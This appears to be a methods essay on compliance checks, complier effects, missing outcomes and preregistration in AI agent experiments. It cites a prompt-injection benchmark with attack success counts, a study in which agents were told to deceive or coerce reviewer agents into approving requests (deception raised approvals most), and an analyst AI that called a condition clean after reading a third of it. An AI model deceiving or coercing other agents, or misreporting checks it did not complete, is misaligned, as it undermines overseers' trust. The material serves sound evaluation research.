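Panthi and Abdelfattah also voided an experiment in which they inserted faults into tool results. An audit found that only 58% of the faults had reached the intended tool, and the log did not contain the altered text that the agents received. When they repeated the experiment, they saved every altered result and a field-by-field comparison with the original. The fault occurred in 152 of 160 runs with one model and 149 of 160 with the other. In most of the remaining runs, the agent never called the targeted tool. Panthi and Abdelfattah disclose that they set the rules for the repeat after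 seeing the first outcomes, so the repeat is weaker evidence than a fresh experiment.

The repeat also provided some evidence of use, the hardest event to establish. The main trace recorded each tool's original result, not the altered one, so a distinctive false value could appear later in the trace only if the agent had copied it into another call or its final answer. One model did this in 12 of 61 runs without warnings, and the other did it in 15 of 61. The true numbers of runs with use may be higher, because an agent can rely on a value without repeating it.

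### Controls that did not take place

Control arms can have interventions of their own. HarnessSafe has four such controls, each of which removes one part of the attack. It replaces the planted content with harmless content, prevents the planted content from persisting, deletes it just before the later task, or replaces the later task with an unrelated one. If the deletion silently failed, attacks would still succeed, and persistence would look less important than it is. If the run crashed instead, the attack would fail and the control would look effective.

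Before reading any outcome, Zhang and colleagues require proof that the software replaced, blocked or removed the right content at the right time and changed nothing else. A control run is invalid if the intervention did not happen or cannot be verified, and an invalid run counts neither for nor against the control. They compare only the 279 cases with a valid result in all five arms.

| Arm | Successful attacks, of 279 |
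|---|---|
| Full attack | 72 |
| Harmless content in place of the planted content | 1 |
| Content prevented from persisting | 7 |
| Content deleted just before the later task | 5 |
| Unrelated later task | 0 |

The differences are large enough to support the conclusion that the attacks needed every part. However, the published files do not link each case's five outcomes, so outsiders can check the totals but not which outcomes belong to the same case.

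HarnessSafe also never counts an unfinished or unsupported workflow as safe. Kimi Code, one of the agents tested, produced a valid result in only 202 of the 328 cases, and 18 of those attacks succeeded, a rate of 8.9%. Counting the other 126 cases as safe would have lowered the rate to 5.5% and made the agent look safer because it could not run the tests. However, the 202 valid cases may not resemble the rest, so the 8.9% rate may not hold for all 328. Zhang and colleagues report each agent's share of valid cases beside its attack success rate, and mark an agent's results as not directly comparable with the others if it does not support some cases.

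### Positive controls and planted faults

A *positive control* is a run in which experimenters know what should happen if everything works. In the Python experiment, the team could put a random number in a file inside the sandbox and ask the agent to report it. The agent should do this easily with a working tool but could only guess without one. A correct answer shows that the harness delivered the tool, ran the call and returned the result, and that the agent used it. An agent in the control arm should fail the same task. If it succeeds, the control runs probably have the tool too.

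A positive control tests only the path it uses. A control that reads one number needs only a very short program, so it would have missed the Windows software that altered every command of at least 8,000 characters. The team would need a second control with a program as long as those the agent writes on real tasks.

Researchers can run the test without a model by replacing the agent with a script. For every task they generate, Kadu and colleagues run one script that has the correct route and others with deliberate limitations. The first must succeed, to show that the task is solvable. To show that the task tests what it should, the limited scripts must fail where they lack necessary information. Each check can return a pass, a violation or a monitor error, and a monitor error blocks the task from being used. Without that third result, a check that crashed might count as a pass.

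These preparations allowed Kadu and colleagues to make a sound comparison of three displays in the clinic task. Claude Opus 5 booked correctly in none of 16 tasks when it saw nothing extra before confirming, in 2 when it saw a reminder and a link to the original record, and in 15 when it saw the new location. The researchers' rules void a run if the application showed the wrong arm's display, if the location changed at the wrong moment, or if a notice appeared on the screen but never reached the model. A run still counts if the agent used up its 48 actions without succeeding or ignored a notice that it could have opened.

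Researchers test the check with *planted faults*, which means they deliberately remove or damage the treatment in some runs and see whether the check flags those runs. They also need to test it on undamaged runs, because a check that rejected every run would catch every planted fault.

### Automated reading of transcripts

A person can carefully read a few dozen transcripts but not thousands, so researchers also use fixed rules or a language model to check them. Both methods need testing against human judgments. A language model that sees only the transcript can badly misidentify causes. For example, one model used as a judge counted commands that software had altered as the agent's mistakes.

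Ye and Lin tested a second tool, a set of fixed rules that assigns a cause to each faulty step in a run. One person labelled 30 runs without seeing the tool's labels. Three runs were too unclear to judge, and the tool's labels matched the person's on 24 of the other 27, or 89%. Even labelling every run clean would have matched on 78%, because the person found no problem in 21 of the 27. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.61 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

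In all three disagreements, the tool had missed a problem, so it found only three of the six faulty runs. It raised no false alarms on the 21 clean runs, which is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 13%. Runs flagged by such a tool would probably deserve attention, but researchers using it to find void runs could not assume that the others were sound.

Counts of flagged steps can also mislead. The tool flagged 41 of Qwen's steps and none of Claude's or GPT-5.1's. But 21 of those steps matched none of its rules, 14 were harness errors, and only 6 were labelled as actual faults.

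### Faults in the checks themselves

Kadu and colleagues tested their checks with damaged copies of saved runs. In one test, GPT-6 specified the damage using only excerpts from the rules and a description of the files, and the researchers implemented it. In a second test, a Gemini agent specified the damage and wrote the program that produced it.

| Who produced the damaged files | Damaged runs caught | Damaged runs accepted as clean | Undamaged runs rejected |
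|---|---|---|---|
| The researchers, from GPT-6's specifications | 24 of 26 | 0 of 26 | 0 of 10 |
| A Gemini agent | 25 of 39 | 12 of 39 | 3 of 16 |

The checks returned no verdict on two damaged runs in each test. They performed much worse in the second test, where the researchers did not help build the faults, although Kadu and colleagues dispute 19 of the verdicts that the Gemini agent expected. The second test is more informative about unexpected faults, because people who build a check tend to plant faults they already have in mind. Even so, the checks did much better than a simple log inspection, which caught only 4 of the 39.

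Kadu and colleagues also list 11 defects they found in their own software during development. For seven, the faulty code had already given a verdict on at least one saved run. One defect concerned arms that never show the agent a notice. The registered table of rules had no entry for these arms, and an early version of the software would have voided 25 agent failures there.

The same software tested whether a run had succeeded before it tested whether the treatment had arrived, so it never checked delivery in the successful runs. Voiding only failures can greatly inflate a score. In an arm with 4 successes and 6 failures, voiding 5 failures would raise the success rate from 40% to 80%. Researchers can look for this fault by reversing the treatment-invariance test. They keep the delivery records fixed, change only the outcome, and check that the compliance verdict stays the same.

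Another rule in the registered plan required that information meant to be shown just before the agent's final decision reach the model. The software recorded whether it had, but never used that record in a verdict. Planting a fault can expose such a gap. When Kadu and colleagues damaged the delivery record in a saved run, the programmed rules accepted the run as clean, although the registered rules would have rejected it.

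## Analysing an experiment in which only some runs were treated

According to the logs of the Python experiment, the agent executed code in 60 runs of the treated arm and did not in the other 140. Suppose it solved its task in 45 of the 60 runs and in 67 of the 140. From these counts and the 100 solved runs in the control arm, the team could calculate three quite different effects of Python.

| Comparison | Calculation | Apparent effect |
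|---|---|---|
| Treated arm with control arm, as assigned | 112/200 − 100/200 | 6 points |
| Treated runs that executed code with treated runs that did not | 45/60 − 67/140 | 27 points |
| Difference as assigned, divided by the compliance rate | 6 / 0.30 | 20 points |

The 6 points are an estimate of the intention-to-treat effect, which is the effect of offering the tool, however often the agent used it. The estimate is unbiased if the team assigned runs to arms at random.

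The 27 points are misleading because randomisation did not determine which treated runs would execute code. The agent may write working programs mostly for tasks it understands well, and it would solve many of those without Python.

The 20 points are the complier effect, here the effect in runs that executed code because they had the tool. If the tool made no difference in the 140 runs that didn't execute code, all 12 extra solutions came from the other 60 runs, a gain of 12/60, or 20 percentage points. *Causal Inference Struggles with Agency on Online Platforms* (2021) gives the same formula for experiments in which nobody in the control arm can get the treatment.

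Under that assumption, the team can also estimate how many solutions the 60 runs would have produced without Python. The 140 runs would still have produced 67 solutions, and subtracting these from the control arm's 100 leaves 33 for the 60 runs.

| Runs | Solved with the tool | Solved without it (inferred) |
|---|---|---|
| 60 that execute code when they can | 45 (75%) | 33 (55%) |
| 140 that do not | 67 (48%) | 67 (48%) |
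| All 200 | 112 (56%) | 100 (50%) |

The 27-point gap therefore consists of a 20-point treatment effect and a 7-point difference that would have existed without treatment. Comparing the 60 runs with the whole control arm gives 25 points, which also overstates the effect, because the control arm includes the counterparts of the 140 less successful runs.

### Uncertainty and sample size

The standard error of the 6-point difference is

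√(0.56 × 0.44 / 200 + 0.50 × 0.50 / 200) ≈ 0.050

or 5 points. The 95% interval is about two standard errors either side, so 6 ± 10 points, or −4 to 16. The data are compatible with a tool that does slight harm and with one that helps a lot. This calculation treats all runs as independent. If both arms used the same 200 tasks, a paired analysis would usually give a narrower interval.

Dividing by 0.30 scales up the interval as well as the estimate, so the complier effect is 20 ± 33 points, or −13 to 53. (Allowing for sampling error in the compliance rate changes the 33 to about 32.) The result estimates the effect among compliers rather than the effect of assignment, but it adds no evidence that Python works.

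Low compliance increases the number of runs an experiment needs. The number needed to detect an effect is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the effect. If the treatment takes place in a share *p* of the runs assigned to it, the difference between the arms is *p* times the complier effect, so the experiment needs about 1/*p*² times as many runs as it would with full compliance.

| Compliance rate | Runs needed, relative to full compliance |
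|---|---|
| 90% | 1.2 times |
| 50% | 4 times |
| 30% | 11 times |
| 10% | 100 times |

With full compliance, about 90 runs per arm would give the team an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 70%. At 30% compliance, the same benefit would raise the average only from 50% to 56%, and the team would need about 1,080 runs per arm. Repairing the software would be cheaper than adding that many runs. If the code had worked in the 30 runs where it was broken, compliance would have been 45%, which would cut the required sample by more than half.

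### The assumptions behind the complier effect

In *Identification of Causal Effects Using Instrumental Variables* (1996), Angrist, Imbens and Rubin set out conditions under which the division gives a causal effect. They sorted units into four types by what each would do under each assignment (*Labour by Design*, 2022). In the Python experiment, a *complier* executes code only with the tool, an *always-taker* executes code in both arms, a *never-taker* in neither arm, and a *defier* only without the tool.

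Random assignment is easy with agents because a script can allocate the runs. Each task should have the same chance of treatment. If hard tasks have more treated runs than easy ones, the arms contain different mixes of tasks. *Causal Identification under Interference* (2026) points out that the denominator of the division may then be wrong.

Runs must also not affect each other. Agents can break this condition when they share a folder, a memory or a rate limit. If treated runs save useful scripts where control runs can find them, the control arm improves and Python appears to help less than it does.

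The assignment must change how often the treatment takes place, which can be checked in the logs (60 executions against none). There must also be no defiers, a condition called *monotonicity*. If control runs cannot execute code, there are no defiers or always-takers. But many agents have a command line in both arms and can run Python through it. If 20 control runs did so, the tool would have raised the execution rate by only 20 percentage points, and the complier effect would be 6 / 0.20 = 30 points. Defiers would also be possible. For example, an agent that would have run a short script from the command line might instead try the new tool, write a malformed call and give up.

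The hardest condition to meet is the *exclusion restriction*, which requires that assignment affect the outcome only by changing whether the treatment takes place. According to *Bridging Methodologies* (2024), a review of Angrist and Imbens's work, it ensures that assignment has no effect on always-takers and never-takers. A tool description in the prompt can easily violate it by changing the agent's behaviour even when the agent never calls the tool. Failed calls also violate it, because the 30 runs with broken code spent steps on error messages that no control run saw.

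The team can test how much this matters. If having the tool available changes the success rate by *b* points in every run, apart from the effect of any executed code, the complier effect is (6 − *b*) / 0.30, so each point of *b* moves the estimate by more than 3 points. The estimate is 20 points when *b* = 0, about 13 when *b* = 2, about 27 when *b* = −2, and zero when *b* = 6. Angrist and colleagues did a similar analysis for the effect of military service on civilian mortality.

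How plausible the exclusion restriction is also depends on what the team counts as treatment, as *Connecting Instrumental Variable methods for causal inference to the Estimand Framework* (2020) notes for clinical trials. If the team counts calls instead of executions, the compliance rate is 45% and the complier effect is 13 points. The team then no longer has to assume that failed calls are harmless, but the result is the effect of trying to run code, whether or not the attempt succeeds.

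Agents also differ from the people for whom economists developed these methods. In a job-training experiment, each person either would or would not attend if invited, so those who would can be called compliers. Whether an agent executes code can vary randomly from one run of a task to the next, so there is no fixed set of "complier tasks". Zhang therefore considers the analogy with complier effects instructive but partial. If the exclusion restriction holds on average for each task, the 20 points are a weighted average over tasks, with weights proportional to how often the agent executes code on each. A task on which it always executes code counts ten times as much as one on which it does so in a tenth of runs.

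### Dropping the runs that did not comply

Removing the runs in which the treatment did not take place and comparing the rest loses the benefit of random assignment, because compliance is a *post-treatment variable*, something measured after assignment that the treatment could have influenced. Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2018), in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment*, checked 75 experimental studies from three leading political science journals and found that researchers had dropped cases or adjusted results using such a variable in 35 of them.

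Montgomery and colleagues ran an experiment showing how misleading it can be to compare subgroups defined by something the treatment affects. They described a state supreme court judge to about 1,200 people and told a random half that Donald Trump had named her as a possible Supreme Court nominee. This lowered support for keeping her in office by 0.21 on a four-point scale. Among participants who placed themselves close to the judge politically, it appeared to raise support by 0.26, and among the others it appeared to lower it by 0.46. But the information about Trump had made the judge seem more conservative, so the treated participants who felt close to her were more conservative than the control participants who did. The treated and control participants within each subgroup were therefore different kinds of people.

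The same thing happens when a team drops runs that fail a check, even if runs in both arms can fail it. Suppose the team compares a long and a short version of an instruction, and removes runs in which truncation deleted the instruction before the decisive step. Runs with the long version fail this check more often, especially long runs on hard tasks. The remaining long-version runs therefore tend to be on easier tasks than the remaining short-version runs.

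The comparison could be biased even if failure rates were equal, because different kinds of runs could fail in each arm. Aronow, Baron and Pinson (2019) make this point about a survey on nuclear weapons in *A Note on Dropping Experimental Subjects who Fail a Manipulation Check*. They repeated the survey with 2,733 people, kept those who failed the check, and found that dropping such people had weakened the original result. The bias therefore does not always favour the researcher's hypothesis.

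Aronow and colleagues also derive bounds for the effect among units that would pass the check in every arm. Suppose each version of the instruction has 200 runs, with these results:

| | Long version | Short version |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the check | 160 | 180 |
| Solved the task, among those that passed | 96 (60%) | 90 (50%) |

Dropping the runs that failed the compliance check gives an apparent benefit of 10 points for the long version. But 40 runs failed the check with the long version and 20 with the short one, so as few as 140 of every 200 runs might pass with both, and which ones is unknown. That would leave 20 surplus runs in the long arm and 40 in the short arm. In the worst case for the long version, its surplus runs all succeeded at the task and the short version's all failed, which gives 76/140 − 90/140 = −10 points. In the best case, these outcomes are reversed, which gives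 96/140 − 50/140 = 33 points. Check-failure rates of 20% and 10% are therefore enough to leave the sign of the effect unknown. For outcomes without a maximum or minimum, the bounds can be infinite.

Selecting tasks before the experiment avoids the problem. In a pilot, the team could run each task several times with the tool and record how often the agent executes code. It might find that the agent executes code in 90% of runs on 50 tasks and in 10% of runs on another 150, which averages to the same 30%. The team could then randomise new runs of the 50 tasks and compare the arms as assigned. If Python adds 20 points when it runs, the comparison needs only about 110 runs per arm, but the result applies only to tasks on which the agent usually executes code.

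Researchers who study people can't always measure them in advance as freely as they could measure agents, because the measurement may prime participants to react differently to the treatment. *Priming bias versus post-treatment bias in experimental designs* (Blackwell, Brown and colleagues, 2025) analyses the trade-off between this risk and the bias that can come from measuring after treatment. Priming is largely not a problem with agents, as long as no memory carries over from the pilot runs.

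### A useless module that appears to add 50 points

Zhang shows that comparing only the treated runs that used the tool with control runs of the same tasks does not isolate the effect of using the tool. This comparison does cancel out differences in task difficulty, because both sides cover the same tasks.

Let *Y*₁ be the result of a run with the module (here, the Python tool) and *Y*₀ the result of a run without it, where 1 means solved and 0 means unsolved. *R* = 1 if the run with the module used it. For a task *x*, *μ*₁(*x*) and *μ*₀(*x*) are the average success rates over many runs with and without the module. The difference within the selected pairs is

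*D* = E[*Y*₁ − *Y*₀ | *R* = 1]

where E[… | *R* = 1] means the average over pairs in which the treated run used the module. Zhang splits *D* into three parts:

*D* = E[*μ*₁(*x*) − *μ*₀(*x*) | *R* = 1] + E[*Y*₁ − *μ*₁(*x*) | *R* = 1] − E[*Y*₀ − *μ*₀(*x*) | *R* = 1]

The first part is the effect of having the module available, averaged over tasks and weighted by how often the agent uses it on each. The second is how much luckier or unluckier than usual the treated runs were when they used the module. The third is the same quantity for their control partners, and it is zero if the two runs in a pair are independent.

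In Zhang's counterexample, all tasks are alike and the module does nothing. Every run tosses a fair coin and succeeds if it lands heads. A run with the module uses it exactly when its coin lands heads, so every run that uses the module succeeds. The independent control runs succeed half the time, so the module appears to raise the success rate by 50 percentage points. This entire apparent gain comes from the second part of the formula. In the pairs that the team discarded, the module appears to lower the success rate by 50 percentage points, and the average over all pairs is zero, which is the true effect.

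If an agent ran code mainly to confirm an answer it had already found, the tool could look more helpful than it is. If the agent turned to Python mainly after making a mistake, the bias would go the other way, and a helpful tool could look harmful.

Giving both runs the same random seed does not reliably solve the problem, because real agents have different prompts in the two arms and the same seed can lead to unrelated choices. It does work in the example if both runs depend on the same coin toss, since the second and third parts then cancel and the module correctly appears to add nothing. Zhang discusses *Skill Following*, in which Cho and Park use shared seeds and select pairs this way. Runs that retrieved a skill did better than runs that did not, but the paired difference on tasks with retrieval was negative. Cho and Park do not claim that the paired figure is an unbiased causal effect,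 and Zhang treats it as a useful diagnostic of their protocol.

Counting tasks that "got worse" has a similar flaw, because some will appear to get worse by chance. If each arm solves every task half the time and the tool has no effect, then with one independent run per arm, the control run will succeed and the treated run will fail on 25% of tasks. With three runs per arm, the treated arm will have fewer successes on about 34% of tasks.

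To isolate the effect of execution, the team would have to randomise at the point of the call. The first time the agent called Python in a run, the harness could either run the program or return a message that the tool was unavailable, with equal probability. Both groups would have seen the same description and made the same kind of call, so side effects of the description would cancel out. The result would still depend on the wording of the message and on whether the agent could try again later.

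### Complier effects in a study of persuasion between agents

*Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports intention-to-treat, filtered and complier estimates side by side. The study tested whether one agent can get another to approve a request it should reject. The second agent acted as a data-protection officer, a code reviewer or a research-methods reviewer. In treated runs, the first agent was instructed to use persuasion, deception or coercion, but it did not always do so.

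The figures below pool six models in the first role and three in the second, with more than 21,000 runs for each type of influence. An attempt means arguing for approval, making a false claim or stating a threat, depending on the column.

| | Persuasion | Deception | Coercion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approvals, as assigned | 19.0 points | 31.4 points | 5.9 points |
| Rise in approvals after filtering runs by behaviour | 18.0 points | 34.3 points | 13.1 points |
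| Rise in attempts due to the instruction | 93.1 points | 75.3 points | 61.6 points |
| Complier effect of an attempt | 20.4 points | 41.7 points | 9.5 points |

The filter kept treated runs only if the first agent attempted the right kind of influence and broke no other rule. It kept 37% of the persuasion runs, 58% of the deception runs and 20% of the coercion runs, compared with 91% of the control runs. For persuasion, all three estimates are close because nearly every instruction led to an attempt. For coercion, the filtered estimate is more than double the effect as assigned and also exceeds the complier effect. Smith and colleagues therefore conclude that it overstates the effect of coercion attempts.

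The complier effects rely on an exclusion restriction that does not hold cleanly. Treated runs in which the first agent did not attempt the influence still had higher approval rates than comparable control runs, by 18 percentage points for deception and 6 for coercion. One likely reason is that control runs ended at the reviewer's first decision, whereas treated runs continued after a rejection and gave the reviewer more chances to approve. Removing this excess lowers the complier effect to about 36 points for deception and 6 for coercion, and leaves the effect for persuasion unchanged. The correction assumes that extra turns raise approval equally whether or not the first agent attempts the influence. It would have been better to let the control runs continue after a rejection too.

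The estimate also depends on how an attempt is defined. When Smith and colleagues counted a false claim only if the agent later admitted to it, the complier effect of deception rose from 41.7 to 48.0 points. For one pair of models it reached 116 points, with a standard error of 6. An approval rate cannot rise by more than 100 points, so at least one assumption must have failed. The stricter definition misses false claims that the agent did not admit, and the formula attributes their effect to the admitted ones.

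Deception has the largest effect by every method, so that finding seems secure. The effect of a coercion attempt is less certain, because the estimates range from about 6 to 13 points depending on the method.

### Failed runs and missing outcomes

The team can repeat a run that ends without a valid outcome if the cause was unrelated to the task, the agent or the arm, such as a provider outage before the first model call. Both arms should follow the same rule for repeats, with the same list of errors and maximum number of attempts, and whoever applies it should not know the run's arm or score.

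A failure that the model caused counts as an outcome. If the agent writes an endless loop and runs out of time, it has failed to solve the task, and repeating the run would give it a second chance. Suppose 20 treated runs timed out this way and the team repeated only those. If the agent solved half of them on the second attempt, the treated arm would gain 10 solutions, or 5 points, which is almost as large as the difference between the arms.

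The two kinds of failure can be hard to tell apart. An agent with an extra tool may send more requests and reach the rate limit more often, even though the error looks like the provider's fault. Zhang describes a study of skill activation, *SkillApt*, whose protocol excluded a pair if either run had an infrastructure failure. Two tasks kept timing out in the arm without the skill, which left 111 of 113 tasks. Losing two tasks can hardly change the result, but timeouts that persist on particular tasks may well be related to those tasks.

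For runs that still have no valid outcome, the team can calculate *worst-case bounds* by assuming the most and least favourable results. If the treated arm has 112 solutions and 10 runs with no outcome, its true total is between 112 and 122. If the control arm has 100 solutions and 6 runs with no outcome, its true total is between 100 and 106.

| Assumption about the missing runs | Treated | Control | Effect |
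|---|---|---|---|
| All treated fail, all control succeed | 112/200 = 56% | 106/200 = 53% | 3 points |
| Left out of the calculation | 112/190 = 59% | 100/194 = 52% | 7 points |
| All treated succeed, all control fail | 122/200 = 61% | 100/200 = 50% | 11 points |

The bounds are 8 points wide, which is the sum of the missing shares (5% and 3%). This width excludes sampling error, which adds roughly another 10 points on each side.

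Bounds are most useful as a warning when many outcomes are missing. Kimi Code, for example, had no valid result in 126 of the 328 HarnessSafe cases. Its attack success rate is 5.5% if all of those cases are counted as safe and 44% if they are all counted as successful attacks. The true rate is unlikely to be near the upper end, but the data alone cannot rule that out.

### Non-use as a finding

One might object that a complier effect overstates the benefit of a tool that the agent mostly ignored. Someone who installs the tool will also have an agent that mostly ignores it, and so will gain about 6 points instead of 20.

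This objection is correct when the decision is whether to deploy the tool. Lobentanzer makes the same argument about AI scribes, whose practical benefit depends on how much doctors use them. Low use can also persist, since the 30–34% rate in the University of California trial covers the whole study period. In a study of another scribe, Abridge, the share of physicians using it rose from 15% to 50% in eight weeks, but the share of notes written with it rose only from 5% to 15%.

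Non-use of the treatment can also be the most important result of a safety test. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused in 95% of the runs in which Smith and colleagues told it to coerce another agent. Someone assessing the risk of deploying that model needs the effect as assigned, which includes the refusals, because a complier effect would leave out this evidence of restraint.

The objection fails when the claim is about the tool's effect once it runs, because most of the treated runs contained no computation. If the agent ignored the tool because its description was vague, a better description might change the result completely.

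Clinical researchers avoid this confusion by defining the *estimand*, the exact quantity a trial is meant to estimate. ICH E9(R1), an addendum to an international guideline on clinical trials, requires five attributes for each estimand, and Zhang applies them to agents. One of them is the handling of *intercurrent events*, which happen after assignment and affect what the outcome means or whether it exists. Zhang's examples for agents include never triggering retrieval, loading a skill but ignoring it, infrastructure failures and running out of budget. The two questions about Python differ as follows.

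| Attribute | Should we offer Python? | What does Python do once it runs? |
|---|---|---|
| Population | All runs of the 200 tasks | Runs that execute code if they have the tool |
| Treatment | Having the tool | Executing code with it |
| Outcome | Task solved | Task solved |
| Runs with no call or with broken code | Keep them and score them as they are | Use them to estimate the compliance rate and the effect as assigned |
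| Summary | Difference in success rates | Difference in success rates |
| Estimate | 6 points | 20 points, if the exclusion restriction holds |

Researchers can report both the effect of access to a treatment and the effect of using it. In *Generative AI in Action*, Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave a random group of human customer-service staff at the online retailer Alibaba access to an assistant that drafts diagnoses and solutions. Staff could use, change or ignore the drafts, so Ni and colleagues estimated both effects. On average, the assistant made service faster and raised customer ratings, but it did not significantly change how many customers came back with the same problem.

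The staff with the best ratings before the experiment used the assistant less than others did, and their service quality fell when they had it. The benefit to willing users was therefore a poor guide to what would happen if the company made everyone use it. Similarly, the 20-point complier effect for the Python tool applies to runs in which the agent chose to write code and ran it successfully. An instruction to run code on every task would extend Python to the other 140 runs, where it may not help, so the team would have to test that instruction as a new treatment.

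## Writing the check into a preregistration

Once the Python team learns that only 60 of its 200 treated runs executed code, it could defensibly report the 6 points as they are, divide them by the compliance rate, repair the software and start again, or void the arm. These options lead to different conclusions, and a team that has already seen the scores will find it hard to choose impartially. It can instead choose beforehand and record its choice in a *preregistration*, a dated, fixed record of an experiment's design, rules and analysis that researchers make before they see the results. This record should include the compliance gate.

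The real examples below come from preprints published in 2026, so they show what some researchers have tried rather than an established practice.

### What a gate has to fix

| Element | What the team decides | What can go wrong if it stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Event | Which event counts as treatment | The same Python runs have a compliance rate of 100%, 45% or 30% |
| Evidence | Which record proves the event | The team accepts the agent's own account when a log is missing |
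| Unit | Whether the gate judges runs, tasks or arms | The team drops single runs and loses the benefit of random assignment |
| Minimum rate | How much compliance is enough | The team calls 30% adequate because the score looks good |
| Action on failure | Whether to stop, repair and rerun, or void | The team repairs arms with poor scores and keeps faulty arms with good ones |
| Limit on reruns | How many attempts it may make | The team reruns the experiment until it likes the result |
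| Access to outcomes | Who may see scores before the gate's decision | The scores influence the decision |

The definition of the event must not include the behaviour under study. Salomon, Israel and colleagues (2026), in *The Librarian Who Refused to Code*, tested how a persona in the system prompt affects coding. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 12 programming tasks under four prompts, one neutral, two describing software engineers and one describing a research librarian. They ran each combination five times, which gave 480 replies. As the librarian, Opus wrote no code in 12 of 60 replies, and its average share of passed tests fell from 92% to 67%. A gate that required each reply to contain code would have thrown out those 12 replies, which were the most striking result. The treatment was the persona, and a hash of the system prompt in each record shows which text the researchers sent.

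Researchers also have to specify how a gate handles runs without a usable outcome. Six GPT-5.5 replies in the same study reached the length limit and contained no text, and four of them came from one engineer persona. Salomon and colleagues reported their results both with and without these replies. The p-value for the difference between the two models in how personas affected output length was 0.008 with them and 0.00003 without them. Both values were below the study's threshold of 0.0083, the first only narrowly.

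### Deriving the minimum rate

The expected difference between the arms is the compliance rate, *c*, times the benefit in the runs where the treatment takes place, *e*. If *d* is the smallest difference that the experiment can reliably detect, the team needs

*c* × *e* ≥ *d*, and therefore *c* ≥ *d* / *e*

If the team expects a benefit of 20 points and can detect a difference of 10, at least 10 / 20 = 50% of treated runs must comply.

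An 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 60% takes about 385 runs per arm. With 200 runs per arm, the Python team can detect a rise of about 14 points. If it assumes that compliance adds 20 points, it needs a compliance rate of 14 / 20 = 70%, or 140 runs. The required rate depends heavily on the assumed benefit.

| Benefit where code runs | Minimum compliance with 385 runs per arm | Minimum compliance with 200 runs per arm |
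|---|---|---|
| 15 points | 67% | 93% |
| 20 points | 50% | 70% |
| 30 points | 33% | 47% |
| 40 points | 25% | 35% |

An optimistic guess for *e* makes the gate lenient, so the safer choice is the smallest benefit that would matter to the team, even if the team hopes for more.

This threshold only ensures that the experiment has a fair chance of finding the effect. Software faults need a separate limit, close to zero. A harness that lost the tool's description in 40% of runs would pass a 50% threshold, even if the losses all fell on the longest tasks.

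### Sizing a pilot

A pilot can show whether the treatment works before the team spends its budget. If the true compliance rate is *p*, the chance that *n* independent runs all comply is *pⁿ*. For *p* = 0.9, this chance is 5.2% with 28 runs and 4.7% with 29. The team therefore needs at least 29 runs, all compliant, to support a rate above 90% with 95% confidence. To allow one failure, it needs at least 46 runs.

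A pilot that requires 29 successes in 29 runs can easily reject a good set-up. An arm with a true execution rate of 95% would pass only 23% of the time, and one with a true rate of 99% would pass 75% of the time. The requirement makes sense for software that should work every time, but it is too strict for something the agent chooses to do. For example, 25 successes in 29 runs are enough to support an execution rate above 70%.

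The calculation assumes that the runs are independent, but repeated runs of one task are not. They share a prompt, packages and roughly the same program, so a fault that affects one will probably affect the others. If all 29 runs use the same easy task, the pilot shows only that the tool works on that task.

Statisticians estimate the loss of information with the formula

effective number of runs = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ)

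where *m* is the number of runs per task and ρ is the correlation between runs of the same task. Thirty runs made up of five on each of six tasks are worth only 10 independent runs if ρ is 0.5, and 10 successes in 10 runs support a rate above 74% instead of 90%. The simplest solution is to use 29 different tasks, drawn at random, with one run each.

*Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation* (Bronder, 2026), a separate study from Bronder's pilot with malformed tool calls, shows how strongly results can depend on the task. GLM-5.2 played a text adventure 10 times in each of four fixed worlds and had to decide whether its quest was complete. It declared the quest complete in 9 of 10 games in one world and in 2 of 10 in another. Testing only one of those two worlds would have given a poor estimate of the rate across all four.

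A pilot also has to cover whole runs. In a later experiment, Bronder varied how a second model, the narrator, described the player's remaining budget. In a short trial, all 48 budget updates contained the correct number. But the analyst, an instance of Claude, reported that the control condition was clean after reading only the first 4 of about 12 passages of narration per condition. A separate instance read all of them and found that the control narrator also exaggerated how little budget was left. Bronder corrected the interpretation and repaired the detection software before starting the main run.

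### Gates that block the start

Salomon and colleagues put five gates in front of their experiment, each of which could stop it.

| Gate | What it required |
|---|---|
| 0 | The list of models matches the locked design |
| 1 | The plan has no blanks, its file hashes match the actual files, and the lead researcher signed it at least 24 hours earlier |
| 2 | Trial runs show that the tasks are neither too easy nor too hard |
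| 3 | Measured variation between runs determines the number of runs per condition |
| 4 | Sampling settings stay fixed, and nobody reads the replies during collection |

The project adopted these rules in response to earlier failures. One experiment had covered six models instead of the planned two, and its plan was unsigned. A proposed test of the pipeline had generated artificial token counts that matched the expected result, and the analysis script would have accepted them as real data. In the final study, according to the gate log, the agent running the experiment made no model calls until the plan was signed. It later stopped again because a setting differed from the signed version.

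Gate 2 did not go as planned because both models solved almost everything in the trials, and the researchers could not make the tasks harder without making them artificial. Before the main run, they signed an amendment that dropped correctness as a main outcome. This was a reasonable way to narrow the claim, since nobody had seen the main results. But an amendment can let a study pass a gate that would have stopped it, so readers need to see the amendments as well as the final plan.

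The gates also missed that the prompt for one task contained notes about its hidden tests. An audit found the notes only after all 40 runs of that task had received the prompt. A hash can confirm that the model received the planned text, but someone still has to check that text for mistakes.

Marsden, Collecutt and Marsden (2026), in *Where Reliability Lives*, used a launch gate to check which software was about to run. They studied agents in a simulated mining settlement, where a central ledger accepts or rejects each action. In two of their experiments, the gate compared the source code, the compiled package and the complete software environment with the registered versions, and blocked the run if any differed. Checking the source code alone had not been enough to distinguish two systems that differed only after compilation.

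### Validity before results

Researchers should determine a gate's verdict before they ask whether the hypothesis held. In *Does the way we write a theory change the program*, Panossian (2026) made this order part of the registered plan. The study tested whether two GPT models write more similar programs from a psychological theory when they receive it as labelled instructions instead of connected prose. One stage changed a single input to the programs, and the other changed two at once. Each stage could receive one of three verdicts.

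| Verdict | Condition | What the plan allowed Panossian to conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid | An integrity or execution rule fails | Nothing about the hypothesis |
| Not supported | The run is valid, but at least one of 27 criteria fails | The hypothesis was not supported under these conditions |
| Supported | The run is valid, and all 27 criteria pass in two versions of the analysis | The stage counts towards a joint verdict on both |

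Panossian gives two reasons for the order. A corrupted run can look like a null result, and a researcher who has seen the numbers has too much freedom to decide whether a fault invalidated the run. The plan also contained the sentences Panossian could publish under each outcome.

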